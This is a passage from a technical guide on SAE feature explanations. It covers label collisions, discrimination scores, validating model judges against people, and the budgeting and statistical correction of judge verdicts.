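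The annotators' notes suggest that labels often leave something out. Notes on the "plural nouns" features include "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages". Only 70 of the 722 features have a note, but 39 of those notes qualify the label with words such as "mostly" or "except". A judge who sees the notes as well as the labels could separate some of these features without further annotation.

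McCann expects language models to produce at least as many collisions as human annotators, but did not test this. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) offers a little evidence that exact collisions may be rarer in machine-written labels, while near-collisions are common. Its search of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B found more than 150 features whose machine-written labels mention coffee. Only three had exactly the same label, "references to coffee".

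Those three features were a false match. They were active on different parts of the same passage about coffee, and amplifying them changed the model's output in different ways. The feature in layer 29 responds to the token "coff", so it is also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and had the model complete a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

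Labels with different wording did little better. Layer 18 has five coffee features, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how active all five features were on them. If the labels captured the differences between the features, each list should have activated its own feature most. That happened for two of the five lists, compared with an average of one expected by chance. The feature for wine and coffee responded mainly to whatever follows "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", and was not active on the word "coffee" by itself. These are hand-picked examples about one subject, so they don't show how often labels fail.

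### Why a detection score misses the problem

A detection score seems like a natural safeguard, but an explanation can predict one feature's activity very well and predict another's equally well.

Suppose one feature activates on coffee as a drink and another on coffee as a crop, and both have the explanation "references to coffee". For each feature, the judge reads 50 passages that activate it and 50 random passages, one of which mentions coffee without activating the feature. The judge accepts all 50 activating passages and wrongly accepts the random one that mentions coffee. The explanation therefore scores 99% for both features, although it doesn't distinguish them.

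McCann proves only that two features with the same explanation must get the same detection score if they are active on exactly the same test texts. This follows directly because the score depends only on the explanation and on which texts activate the feature. Real features seldom meet this condition exactly. The larger practical problem is that randomly chosen passages rarely include ones that activate only one of two similar features.

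Detection scores can still reveal that a label is vague if it describes something common. If a feature is active only on plural nouns in scientific writing but is labeled "plural nouns", a judge using that label will wrongly accept many random passages, because most contain a plural noun, and the score will fall. A similarly vague label about coffee would barely lower the score, because random text rarely mentions coffee.

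### The discrimination score

McCann proposes a score that tests an explanation against the features it is most likely to be confused with. For a feature *f* with explanation *E*, it works as follows:

1. Find the *k* features whose activity overlaps most with that of *f*. The measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.
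2. For each of these neighbours *g*, sample *m* pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates *f* but not *g*, and the other activates *g* but not *f*.
3. Give the judge the explanation *E* and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature it describes.
4. Count how often the judge gives the higher rating to the text that activates *f*, and average the result over all the neighbours.

If *J*(*t*, *E*) is the judge's rating of text *t*, and *t*⁺ and *t*⁻ are the texts that activate only *f* and only *g*, the score is

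$$S(f) = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{g}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathbf{1}\{J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\}$$

where **1** is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Of the two plural-noun features from the start of the section, *f* is active in scientific writing and *g* is active after prepositions. The sentence "The dye spread through the cells" would activate both, so it isn't useful for this test. The table shows four invented pairs of texts that would be useful, with possible ratings under two explanations of *f*. In each cell, the first rating is for the text that activates *f*.

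| Activates only *f* | Activates only *g* | "Plural nouns" | "Plural nouns in scientific writing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes digest proteins | She parked near the cars | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.10 |
| These neurons fire slowly | He walked past the shops | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| The electrons lose energy | They sat under the trees | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Both acids corrode copper | We left without the boys | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.10 |

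The more specific explanation gets all four pairs right and scores 1. "Plural nouns" gets one right, gets one wrong and ties on the other two. McCann says that an explanation true of both features should score about 0.5, but the formula counts ties as zero, so this one scores 0.25. Counting each tie as half a success raises the score to 0.5. This matters because ties are likely when model judges give round numbers, as they often do.

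With ties counted this way, two features that share an explanation can't both score well against each other. The test of *g* against *f* can use the same texts with their roles reversed, so each success for one feature is a failure for the other, and their two scores average 0.5.

McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, which makes 32 pairs. Each pair contains two texts, so the judge makes 64 calls per feature if it rates one text at a time. McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, but the estimate counts pairs rather than calls and treats a whole detection score as one call. A detection score based on 40 separately rated texts takes 40 calls, so 64 calls is only 1.6 times as many. Reusing texts reduces the number further. If the same four texts activate *f* and none of its eight neighbours, the judge rates those four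 once and 32 others, for a total of 36 calls.

The texts need to be short, because a page of ordinary prose probably contains plural nouns of nearly every kind and would activate both features. The score also means little when *f* and *g* are near-copies. The few texts that activate only one of them will mostly reflect noise, so a score near 0.5 doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

McCann has not tried the score with a model judge, so there are no results on how well typical explanations do. The reasoning is sound, however, and Lamsiyah and colleagues also consider an explanation's ability to distinguish a feature from similar ones stronger evidence than its ability to predict activity on unseen text.

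McCann's alternative, which needs no extra calls, is to divide an explanation's detection score by the number of features with that explanation. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would drop to 0.009. This penalises true counterparts as heavily as false matches, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word to each label.

### Comparing the evidence instead of the labels

The most direct way to avoid collisions is to show the judge activating examples of both features. But because "coffee" is much more common than "coffin", the strongest examples of the layer-29 feature might all be about coffee. A better sample includes passages that activate both features, passages that activate only the first, and passages that activate only the second. The passages that activate only the layer-29 feature should include some about coffins.

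The judge then tries to state a rule that separates the last two groups. To check that the rule holds beyond the sample, the researcher can ask a second judge to apply it to new passages. If the rule still works, the features differ in a way that someone can describe. The researcher should also report how much the features overlap. When two features share 95% of their active tokens, a real difference in the other 5% may matter to someone tracing a computation but not to someone counting how many features recur across training runs.

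Another approach is to test whether one feature's explanation predicts the other's activity. Suppose the features respond to jazz and to music in general, and the test has 20 passages about jazz, 20 about other music and 20 about cooking. A judge who applies each explanation perfectly would make these errors:

| Explanation | Feature tested | Missed passages | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | Jazz | 0 | 0 |
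| Jazz | Music | 20 | 0 |
| Music | Jazz | 0 | 20 |
| Music | Music | 0 | 0 |

Each explanation is right on 67% of the passages when applied to the other feature, so accuracy alone shows only that the features differ. The type of error shows that the jazz feature is narrower. Without the passages about other music, all four rows would have perfect scores and the features would appear identical. The test also requires that each explanation work for its own feature and that the two explanations be worded differently.

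A researcher can run a similar test without asking a judge to predict anything. *SAEExplainer* checks an explanation by having a language model write ten sentences from it, running them through the model under study, and counting how many raise the feature's activity above half its highest recorded value. For a pair of features, the researcher would generate sentences from one feature's explanation and measure the other feature's activity. Testing an explanation this way can show that it is wrong. GPT-5 described one Llama feature as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence full of such verbs did not activate it at all, while a sentence listing film titles with the word "Hates" activated it strongly. A judge who trusted GPT-5's explanation could have matched this feature with one that does respond to those verbs.

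Sentences written from an explanation can't reveal activity that the explanation leaves out. A language model asked to write about coffee is unlikely to mention coffins, so the layer-19 and layer-29 features could both pass. Only ordinary text, or examples chosen because the two features respond to them differently, would reveal the difference.

Neither approach shows whether two features have the same effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to find what a feature promotes. The quicker method projects the feature's direction onto the vocabulary, as Neuronpedia does for its lists of promoted words. The other amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records the average change in the score of every possible next token. To compare two features,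 a researcher can calculate the cosine similarity of these changes or show a judge the tokens whose scores changed most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether descriptions predict these effects. They had the model write 12 short texts while they amplified a feature, and two more sets of 12 while they amplified other features chosen at random. A judge then picked the set that best fitted the description. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge picked the right set 49% of the time using descriptions based on activating examples and 56% of the time using descriptions based on vocabulary projection. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The test would be more useful for detecting collisions if one of the other features were a close neighbour, since even a vague description can easily be enough to tell a feature from random ones.

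Evidence about inputs and evidence about effects can lead to opposite verdicts. Zhang and Wang describe two features in a Pythia dictionary, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "its" and "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven in common. A judge who read the examples would probably call the features related but distinct. Zhang and Wang then added each feature's direction to the hidden state at places where neither was naturally active. The two directions changed the model's output in almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.943 between the effects. The features are therefore close to interchangeable for someone studying what they contribute to the output, but not for someone studying what the model detects in its input.

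### Testing explainers for collisions

Better explanations can prevent some collisions. *SAEExplainer* trains a language model to explain a feature from its direction. The model first learns from Neuronpedia's explanations, then generates six of its own for each feature. Another model writes four texts from each explanation. Further training favours the explanations whose texts activate the feature most strongly, which discourages vague ones.

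To test for collisions, the researchers took 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, none of which had been used in the training. These features form almost two million pairs. The researchers defined the 10% of pairs with the lowest cosine similarity between their directions as distant. They then used text embeddings to measure how similar the two explanations in each pair were. A distant pair counted as a collision if its explanations were among the most similar 10% of all pairs.

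| Source of explanations | Collisions among distant pairs | Average explanation similarity of distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on Neuronpedia | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| *SAEExplainer* | 3.74% | 0.383 |

The order is the same on both measures, and the examples show where some of the improvement comes from. Neuronpedia describes one of two distant features as "technical terms related to" web development and the other as "technical terms related to" databases. *SAEExplainer* describes the first as HTML and CSS elements and the second as code for filling and updating databases.

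Shuffling the explanations at random among the features would produce a collision rate of about 10%, so Neuronpedia's default explanations do worse than shuffled ones. Some of that may be due to the test, because cosine similarity can be negative and the lowest 10% may include directions that point partly in opposite ways. Features with such directions can be closely related in meaning. For example, a feature that promotes singular verbs and one that promotes plural verbs could have opposed directions and rightly have similar explanations. Directions are also only a moderate guide to meaning. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.42 between the similarity of features' directions and the similarity of their explanations.

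The rate also doesn't show how many explanations are vague, only whether similar explanations belong to features with similar directions. The cutoff always selects the most similar 10% of pairs, whether the explanations are precise or nearly all alike. The average similarity in the last column doesn't have this problem, but shared phrasing can raise it.

More specific explanations can also cause a judge to miss a true match. When the researchers generated more candidate explanations per feature, texts written from the selected explanations activated the features more reliably, but the explanations described the features' effects less well. The researchers suggest that selecting for strong activity narrows the explanation. For the same feature, the selected explanation might then describe one striking detail in the first training run and a different one in the second.

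### One feature with two descriptions

Judges miss matches even when both explanations are reasonable. Meng and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations are all on the word "forever". Their explainer labels it "forever", while Neuronpedia's explanation is "lasting, enduring, eternal states". If those explanations were for features from two training runs, a strict judge could decide that one feature responds to a word and the other to a concept.

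People also describe features at different levels. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers outside the project to label features, and noticed that these volunteers often named a subject, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. A feature active on plural nouns in political news could therefore be labeled "politics" or "plural nouns", depending on who described it.

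The disagreement is greater when the descriptions rest on different evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma 2 features, one based on activating examples and the other on the words that the feature promotes. They included only descriptions that had passed tests of their accuracy, and classified the relation between each pair by hand:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
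|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| Promoted words are a more general version of the activating pattern | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature is active on sentences about business and competition and promotes words related to war. Together, these two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A judge who compared "business competition" with "war" would reject the match because they seem unrelated, even though both describe the same feature.

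Researchers can avoid many of these errors by using the same explainer, prompt and type of evidence for both features. If they want to compare effects as well as activating patterns, they should describe the two separately for each feature, then compare effects with effects and patterns with patterns. Writing several explanations of each feature also helps, because the verdicts will disagree if a match depends on one choice of wording. When the explanations disagree but the features' activity is closely correlated, the judge should recheck the activating examples before rejecting the match.

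## Checking a model judge against people

Before a researcher lets a model judge grade thousands of pairs, they need to know how often its verdicts would match a careful person's. To find out, they have people and the model grade the same pairs without seeing each other's answers. The people follow the protocol for human raters, and the model gets the same instructions and choice of verdicts. If the researcher adjusts the prompt after seeing where the model went wrong, they need new pairs for the final comparison, because a prompt fitted to one set of pairs will look better on that set than on others.

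What people read determines what the comparison measures. If people and the model both read written explanations, the comparison tests only the judge. If people read activating examples while the model reads explanations, it also tests the explainer. Both comparisons are worth running on the same pairs. If the model matches people on 90% of pairs when everyone reads explanations, but on only 70% when people read the examples, most of the errors come from the explanations, and a better judge would fix few of them.

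### Agreement, kappa and the two kinds of error

Suppose a person and a model each judge 100 pairs:

| | Model: same | Model: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: same** | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| **Person: different** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 92 | 8 | 100 |

They agree on 86 + 4 = 90 pairs, so their percentage agreement is 90%. But a judge that answered "same" every time would agree with this person just as often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach if they kept their overall shares of "same" and "different" but gave their answers at random:

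$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two such raters would both say "same" for 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of pairs and both say "different" for 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8%, so *p*ₑ is 0.836. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the judge that always answers "same" gets 0.

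Neither figure shows which mistakes the model makes, but sensitivity and specificity do. Sensitivity is the share of the person's "same" pairs that the model also calls "same", here 86 of 90, or 96%. Specificity is the equivalent share for "different" pairs, here 4 of 10, or 40%. This model would be a poor choice for removing duplicates, because it would merge 60% of the pairs the person would keep apart.

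That 40% comes from only ten pairs, so the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. With 100 pairs that the person called "different", the range would narrow to 31–50%. A validation sample therefore needs plenty of pairs that people reject, including hard negatives, even if such pairs are rare in the study.

Kappa also depends on the mix of pairs. If half the pairs are true matches, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80. If nine-tenths are true matches, the same judge has a kappa of 0.59, although its percentage agreement is still 90%. Kappas from studies with different mixes therefore aren't directly comparable, so it helps if studies report the whole table of counts.

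For graded verdicts, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two rankings match. It ignores differences of scale, so a judge that scores every pair two points higher than people do has a perfect rank correlation, even though it will accept more pairs at any fixed cut-off. Weighted kappa penalises that shift because it counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two grades are. "Cannot tell" verdicts can't be ranked, so researchers have to report them separately.

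Sensitivity and specificity are calculated as if the person's verdict were always correct. But the forced-choice test with images suggested that people miss matches too. When the person and the model disagree about a pair, someone should reread it with more activating examples before concluding that the model is wrong.

### The alternative annotator test

Comparing the model with one person can't show whether the model disagrees with people more than people disagree with each other. With three or more annotators, a researcher can use the alternative annotator test (Calderon et al., 2025), which checks whether the model could replace one of the annotators.

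The researcher leaves out one annotator, A, and compares both A's answers and the model's with those of the remaining annotators. On each item, the one who agrees with more of the remaining annotators wins, and a tie counts as a win for both. Suppose the model does worse than A on ten of 100 items, better on five and equally well on 85. The model then wins on 90% of items and A on 95%.

The researcher also sets a tolerance in advance, which lets the model do slightly worse than a person because its verdicts are much cheaper. With a tolerance of 0.15, the model passes against A if a statistical test shows that its share of wins is less than 15 percentage points below A's. Here the gap is five points and the p-value is about 0.005, so the model passes. The researcher repeats the test for every annotator. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the model passes, and a rate of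 at least 0.5 justifies using the model as a substitute.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4o mini, the model they used to decide which of three sets of generated texts fits a feature's description. Three graduate students did the same task for 100 features, half from Gemma 2 2B and half from Llama 3.1 8B. With a tolerance of 0.15, the model passed against all three students, a winning rate of 1 (p = 0.03). The researchers report that it did better than the students, and suggest that people struggle to notice subtle changes spread over many texts.

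If so, the students were also an imperfect standard. The test judges a model only by the other annotators' answers, so a model can match a confused group more easily than a careful one. Reporting how often the annotators agree with each other would show how hard the standard was to meet.

A different problem is that easy items can hide a model's errors on difficult ones. Suppose the annotators and the model all agree on 92 of 100 pairs, and the model contradicts a unanimous group on the other eight. The gap is only eight points, so the model passes with a tolerance of 0.15, even though it got every difficult pair wrong. For same-meaning verdicts, those eight pairs could well be the hard negatives, so the researcher should run the test on hard negatives separately.

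### What the published checks validated

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test and three checks from 2026 all concern model judges of SAE features, but none covered judgments about whether two features share a meaning.

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge predicts which passages activate a feature, the task behind the detection score. For each of 30 Gemma 2 features, three annotators each read activating passages, wrote an explanation, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. The judge, GPT-5-mini, made predictions for the same new passages from a model-written explanation. Across 450 predictions per annotator, the judge agreed with the annotators 97.3% of the time on average. But when the researchers converted the predictions into interpretability scores, the judge's scores correlated with the annotators' at only 0.74 on average, with a range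 of 0.63 to 0.86.

The two figures are compatible because many predictions are easy. In a sample prompt, the explanation describes round or circular shapes, and one of the easy passages is about Facebook. Only a few passages are harder, such as one that mentions the "eleventh round" of a competition. Agreement of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements per annotator. Each feature has only 15 predictions, so one disagreement can move its score by almost seven points, enough to reorder features with close scores. The judge is therefore more reliable for single predictions than for ranking features. Because the annotators wrote their own explanations, the study tested explaining and predicting together.

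Jin and colleagues also rescored the features with GPT-5. For each of five SAE designs, its scores correlated with those of GPT-5-mini at between 0.81 and 0.94. Because the two models are related, they could still share errors, as could GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge in *From Input to Output*, had a different task. It scored from 1 to 5 how well an account of a feature links what activates the feature to what the feature promotes, and a score of at least 4 passed. One feature, for example, is active on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu. Two of the paper's authors rated 40 features without seeing the model's scores or each other's. They agreed on whether the account passed for 37 features (92.5%), with a kappa of 0.826. The model's decisions matched one researcher's on 38 features and the other's on 37, so it agreed with each of them about as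 often as they agreed with each other. The sample is small, however, and 38 matches out of 40 are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 83% to 99%.

The same two people had a kappa of only 0.576 on the labels "Equivalent", "Shift" and "Break", which are closer to a same-meaning judgement. So two raters can agree well on one question about a set of features and less well on another question about the same features.

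A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rescored the accounts from the full study of 250 features and matched DeepSeek's pass decisions only 80.4% of the time. The pass mark probably explains part of the disagreement. Raising it from 4 to 5 cut the share of features that passed all the study's criteria from 80% to 16.4%. Almost two-thirds of the features must have scored exactly 4, and a judge one point stricter would have failed them. The 40 features that people rated came from across the range of scores, which may have made agreement easier.

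Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two model judges and used no human raters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated the coherence of 75 features from 1 to 5, using the 15 contexts that activated each feature most strongly. Anonymous labels hid which of three SAEs each feature came from. The two models' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. Agreement between models from different companies is stronger evidence than agreement within one family, but both models could still overrate features whose contexts simply repeat a word.

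### Judges differ in scale

Good average agreement with people can hide errors that depend on how the researcher presents a pair. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) measured several ways that presentation affects scores. The researchers took passages of one to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and altered one sentence by inserting "not", replacing a name, place or date, or swapping "and" with "or". Seven models then scored how similar the original and altered passages were in meaning, from 0 to 100. Nobody knows the correct score for such a pair, so the results show what changes a judge's scores but not which scores are right.

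All seven models scored "not" as the most serious change and the swap of "and" and "or" as the least serious, but they used very different scales. For single-sentence passages, the average score for a sentence and its negation ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o gave 16% of pairs a score that high. A cut-off that suits one judge could therefore accept almost every pair with another, even if the two rank the pairs alike. Anyone who switches judge models has to repeat the validation.

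### Order, length and surrounding text

The order in which a model reads two candidates can affect its choice between them. When it judges a pair in both orders, "same" should remain "same", and "first is narrower" should become "second is narrower". Some verdicts will also change at random, so the researcher needs to repeat some pairs in the original order. If 15% of verdicts are inconsistent after a swap and 6% after a plain repeat, order probably accounts for about nine of the 15 percentage points.

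Randomising the order is a weaker safeguard, because it balances the errors without removing them. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, had a judge choose which of two lists of feature descriptions more fully described one turn in a conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, features from their new type of SAE won 83.1% of the comparisons. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to enforce a format, these features' share fell to 49.1%, no better than chance. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the same change raised their share from 62.7% to 82.7%.

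Der and colleagues dropped the technique for their main results. They had randomised the order of the lists, so a judge that always picked the first list would also have given each side about half the wins. Showing each comparison in both orders would reveal whether the judge had done this.

Order can also matter within the text shown for each feature. Aksoy and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores were up to 5.3 points lower, and Gemma 4's up to 6.0 points lower, when the altered sentence came in the first half of the passage rather than the second. The difference was at most about one point for the other five models. A judge that reads ten activating passages per feature might likewise give too much weight to the first few. Shuffling the passages and judging the pair again would show whether their order affects the score.

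All seven models gave higher scores to longer passages. This makes sense for documents, because one altered sentence is a smaller part of a long text. For features, it could cause false matches, because the coffin passage that separates two coffee features is just as informative in a list of 20 as in a list of five. To test for this, the researcher can have the model judge the same hard negatives with short and long lists, keeping the passages that separate the features in both. For written explanations, the researcher can pad one of them with words that add no information.

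Unrelated text also made the judges more lenient. When Aksoy and colleagues surrounded the altered sentence with sentences from a different article, the average score rose in 19 of 21 combinations of model and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. They think the original context made the change more serious because the altered sentence could contradict the sentences around it. The text around a feature's marked words often has little to do with them, so a researcher should check whether removing it changes the verdicts.

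### The wording of the prompt and the explanations

Changing the scoring instructions had effects as large as any of these. Aksoy and colleagues' original prompt described what scores in each quarter of the scale meant. Removing these descriptions raised Gemma 4's average score for passages with a negated sentence from 81 to 91, while using a rubric that reserves the top scores for equivalent meaning lowered it to 64. Removing the descriptions also reduced Gemma's penalty for early changes from 6.0 points to 0.9, so a bias measured with one prompt may not apply to another. In one set of comparisons, GPT-4o used the 100-point scale almost like a short list of categories, with 78% of its scores at 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76, the numbers on either side of the boundaries between quarters.

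A researcher can test the prompt by rewording it in several ways that shouldn't change its meaning and reporting the range of results. Li and colleagues and Goel and colleagues gave their judges opposite rules for doubtful cases. A separate test, in which the judge labels the same pairs under a lenient rule and a strict one, shows how much the results depend on that choice. If the judge calls 62% of pairs "same" under the lenient rule and 48% under the strict one, then about 14% of the pairs are doubtful.

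The explanations should be tested in the same way, by checking that the judge's verdict stays the same when an explanation is paraphrased and changes when a small edit alters its meaning. For example, "nouns after a preposition" and "nouns before a preposition" differ by one word but describe different features. Aksoy and colleagues point out that their negated sentences always contained an inserted "not", so a judge could have lowered its scores because of that word, without understanding the sentence. Including pairs such as "plural nouns" and "nouns that are not singular", which share a meaning although only one contains "not", would reveal whether a judge does this.

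### Pairs with known answers

Some errors show up only when the researcher already knows the answer. Aksoy and colleagues had Gemma 4 compare passages with exact copies of themselves. Under the three prompts that had it give a score directly, it scored the copies at 100 in more than 99% of cases. Under a fourth prompt, it broke each passage into short subject-relation-object statements, and a program calculated how many the two passages shared.

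The fourth method gave identical passages an average score of only 58, even though it sounds more objective. The scores were low because the model often extracted different statements from the same text. One sentence about the christening of a ship scored 33 against itself because the model called the subject "the half-built sloop" on one reading and "Stork", the ship's name, on the other. An altered passage scored higher than an identical pair of the same length about 40% of the time. Without testing identical passages, the researchers might have taken the low scores as evidence that the passages differed.

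A judge should accept split-feature pairs, just as it should accept the identical passages, and reject shuffled pairs. Neither kind of pair needs human labels, so a researcher can mix some into every batch and notice quickly if an update to the judge model changes its behaviour. These pairs don't replace a comparison with people, because a judge can get them all right and still say that a jazz feature and a music feature share a meaning.

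### When related models write and judge

If one model writes both explanations in a pair, its phrasing can make them look alike. To measure this effect, the researcher has a second model write one explanation in each shuffled pair. If the judge accepts 8% of shuffled pairs when one model wrote both explanations and 3% when two models did, shared phrasing probably accounts for about five of those eight percentage points.

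The judge may also favour explanations written by models from its own family. In Der and colleagues' study, Claude models wrote the feature descriptions and the conversation summaries, and also did the judging. The researchers list their reliance on model-written text as a limitation, and they added a check with text embeddings. Their new SAE still ranked first in that check, but another method rose from fourth to second. The check used the same descriptions, so it couldn't expose errors in them. In *From Input to Output*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged the accounts, so the researchers also used GPT-5.6 Sol.

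A second judge may disagree simply because it is stricter. To isolate a preference for its own family, the researcher needs two explainers and two judges, with each judge reading both sets of explanations. Suppose these are the shares of hard negatives, confirmed by people, that each judge wrongly accepts:

| | Explanations by model A | Explanations by model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 30% | 20% |
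| **Judge B** | 24% | 22% |

Judge B's error rate is two points higher with A's explanations than with B's, which suggests that A's are slightly vaguer. Judge A's error rate is ten points higher with A's explanations. The extra eight points come from pairing judges with explainers from their own family. In this example, it is safest to have model B write the explanations and model A judge them.

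## Dividing a budget between people and models

A model that misjudges nearly one pair in five can still give an accurate estimate of how many features match if people check some of its judgments. A human judgment can cost a thousand times as much as one from a cheap model, so the researcher has to choose how many pairs people should check, and which ones.

### What a verdict costs

In July 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving came from scoring the explanations differently. In the older approach, a model predicted the feature's activation on every token, which took about 24,000 tokens of input for five passages. In the newer one, the model only identified which of the five passages activate the feature, which took fewer than 800 tokens.

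Prices have fallen since then. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, one explanation and one five-passage scoring call for each of the 1.5 million features would cost about $290.

For a study of 5,000 pairs, suppose that each feature appears in only one pair, so there are 10,000 features. EleutherAI's explanation prompts averaged 963 tokens, including about 566 tokens of activating examples, and the explanations averaged 30 tokens. A call that compares two explanations might need 600 tokens of input, and one that compares two sets of examples 1,600, with 60 tokens for the answer. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, the costs are roughly these:

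| Task | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the explanations | $1.10 | $22 | $89 |
| Compare the explanations | $0.90 | $18 | $72 |
| Compare activating examples instead | $1.90 | $38 | $152 |
| Give every explanation a detection score | $12 | $235 | $939 |

In September 2026, OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6 Luna as Anthropic did for Haiku 5.5, and the same for GPT-6 Sol as for Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists discounts of 30% to 40% on slower requests to some models, including GPT-6 Luna. A judge that writes 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning before each answer would add $5 to the Haiku bill and $400 to the Fable bill.

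Comparing two features' examples directly costs about as much as writing explanations and comparing those, and it avoids the explainer's mistakes. Using explanations costs less only if they already exist or if each feature appears in many pairs. Checking the explanations costs the most. EleutherAI's detection test uses 70 passages per feature, which takes 14 model calls, and McCann's discrimination score could take 64 calls per feature, or 640,000 calls for 10,000 features.

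People's time has no list price, so these rates are assumptions. If a trained rater costs $25 an hour and needs a minute to read two sets of passages, 5,000 verdicts take 83 hours and cost about $2,100. If an interpretability researcher costs $100 an hour and spends three minutes on each pair, the same study takes 250 hours and costs $25,000. Both estimates allow more time per pair than the five-second trials in the image study because reading 20 passages takes longer than glancing at two grids of pictures.

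### Correcting the rate with the judge's error rates

Suppose a model judge calls 55% of the 5,000 pairs "same". People have also judged some of the pairs, and their verdicts show that the model accepts 90% of true matches (a sensitivity of 0.90) and 25% of the other pairs (a specificity of 0.75). If θ is the true share of matches, the share that the model accepts is

$$p = 0.90\,\theta + 0.25\,(1-\theta)$$

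Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.55 - 0.25}{0.90 - 0.25} \approx 0.46$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model judges. In this example, about 2,308 of the 5,000 pairs are true matches. The model accepts 2,077 of them and 673 pairs that don't match, for a total of 2,750, or 55% of all pairs.

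The correction changes the total but not the individual verdicts. About a quarter of the pairs that the model called "same" are still mislabeled, and the calculation doesn't identify which ones. A researcher who deleted one feature from each of the 2,750 pairs as a duplicate would still lose hundreds of distinct features.

Lee and colleagues point out that an uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. This judge overestimates the share of matches when the true share is below about 71% and underestimates it above that. The judge also makes samples look more alike than they are. If one matching method is right for 90% of features and another for 10%, the judge accepts 83.5% of the first method's pairs and 31.5% of the second's, which shrinks the gap from 80 percentage points to 52.

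### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use the human verdicts is to measure how far the model's average is from people's on the same pairs, then adjust the model's average on the remaining pairs by that amount. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method and related it to an estimator long used in survey sampling. If *H* is the share of pairs that people call "same" and *M* the share that the model does, the estimate is

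$$\hat{\theta} = M_{\text{rest}} + (H_{\text{sample}} - M_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose people call 92 of 200 randomly chosen pairs "same" (46%), and the model calls 112 of them "same" (56%), a difference of −10 percentage points. If the model calls 55% of the other 5,000 pairs "same", the estimate is 55% minus 10 points, or 45%. That is slightly below the 46% from people alone because, by chance, the 200 pairs included a slightly larger share that the model calls "same".

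The method is precise when the human-minus-model difference varies little from pair to pair. With *m* pairs judged by both and *n* others judged only by the model, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(H - M)}{m} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(M)}{n}}$$

where the variances are those of verdicts on single pairs, scored 1 for "same" and 0 for anything else. For the judge above, the difference has a variance of 0.173. The human verdicts themselves have a variance of 0.249, so the judge removes less than a third of it. The standard error falls only from 0.035 to 0.030, and the 200 human labels become worth about 270.

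A tuned version multiplies the model's contribution by a weight λ:

$$\hat{\theta} = H_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(M_{\text{rest}} - M_{\text{sample}})$$

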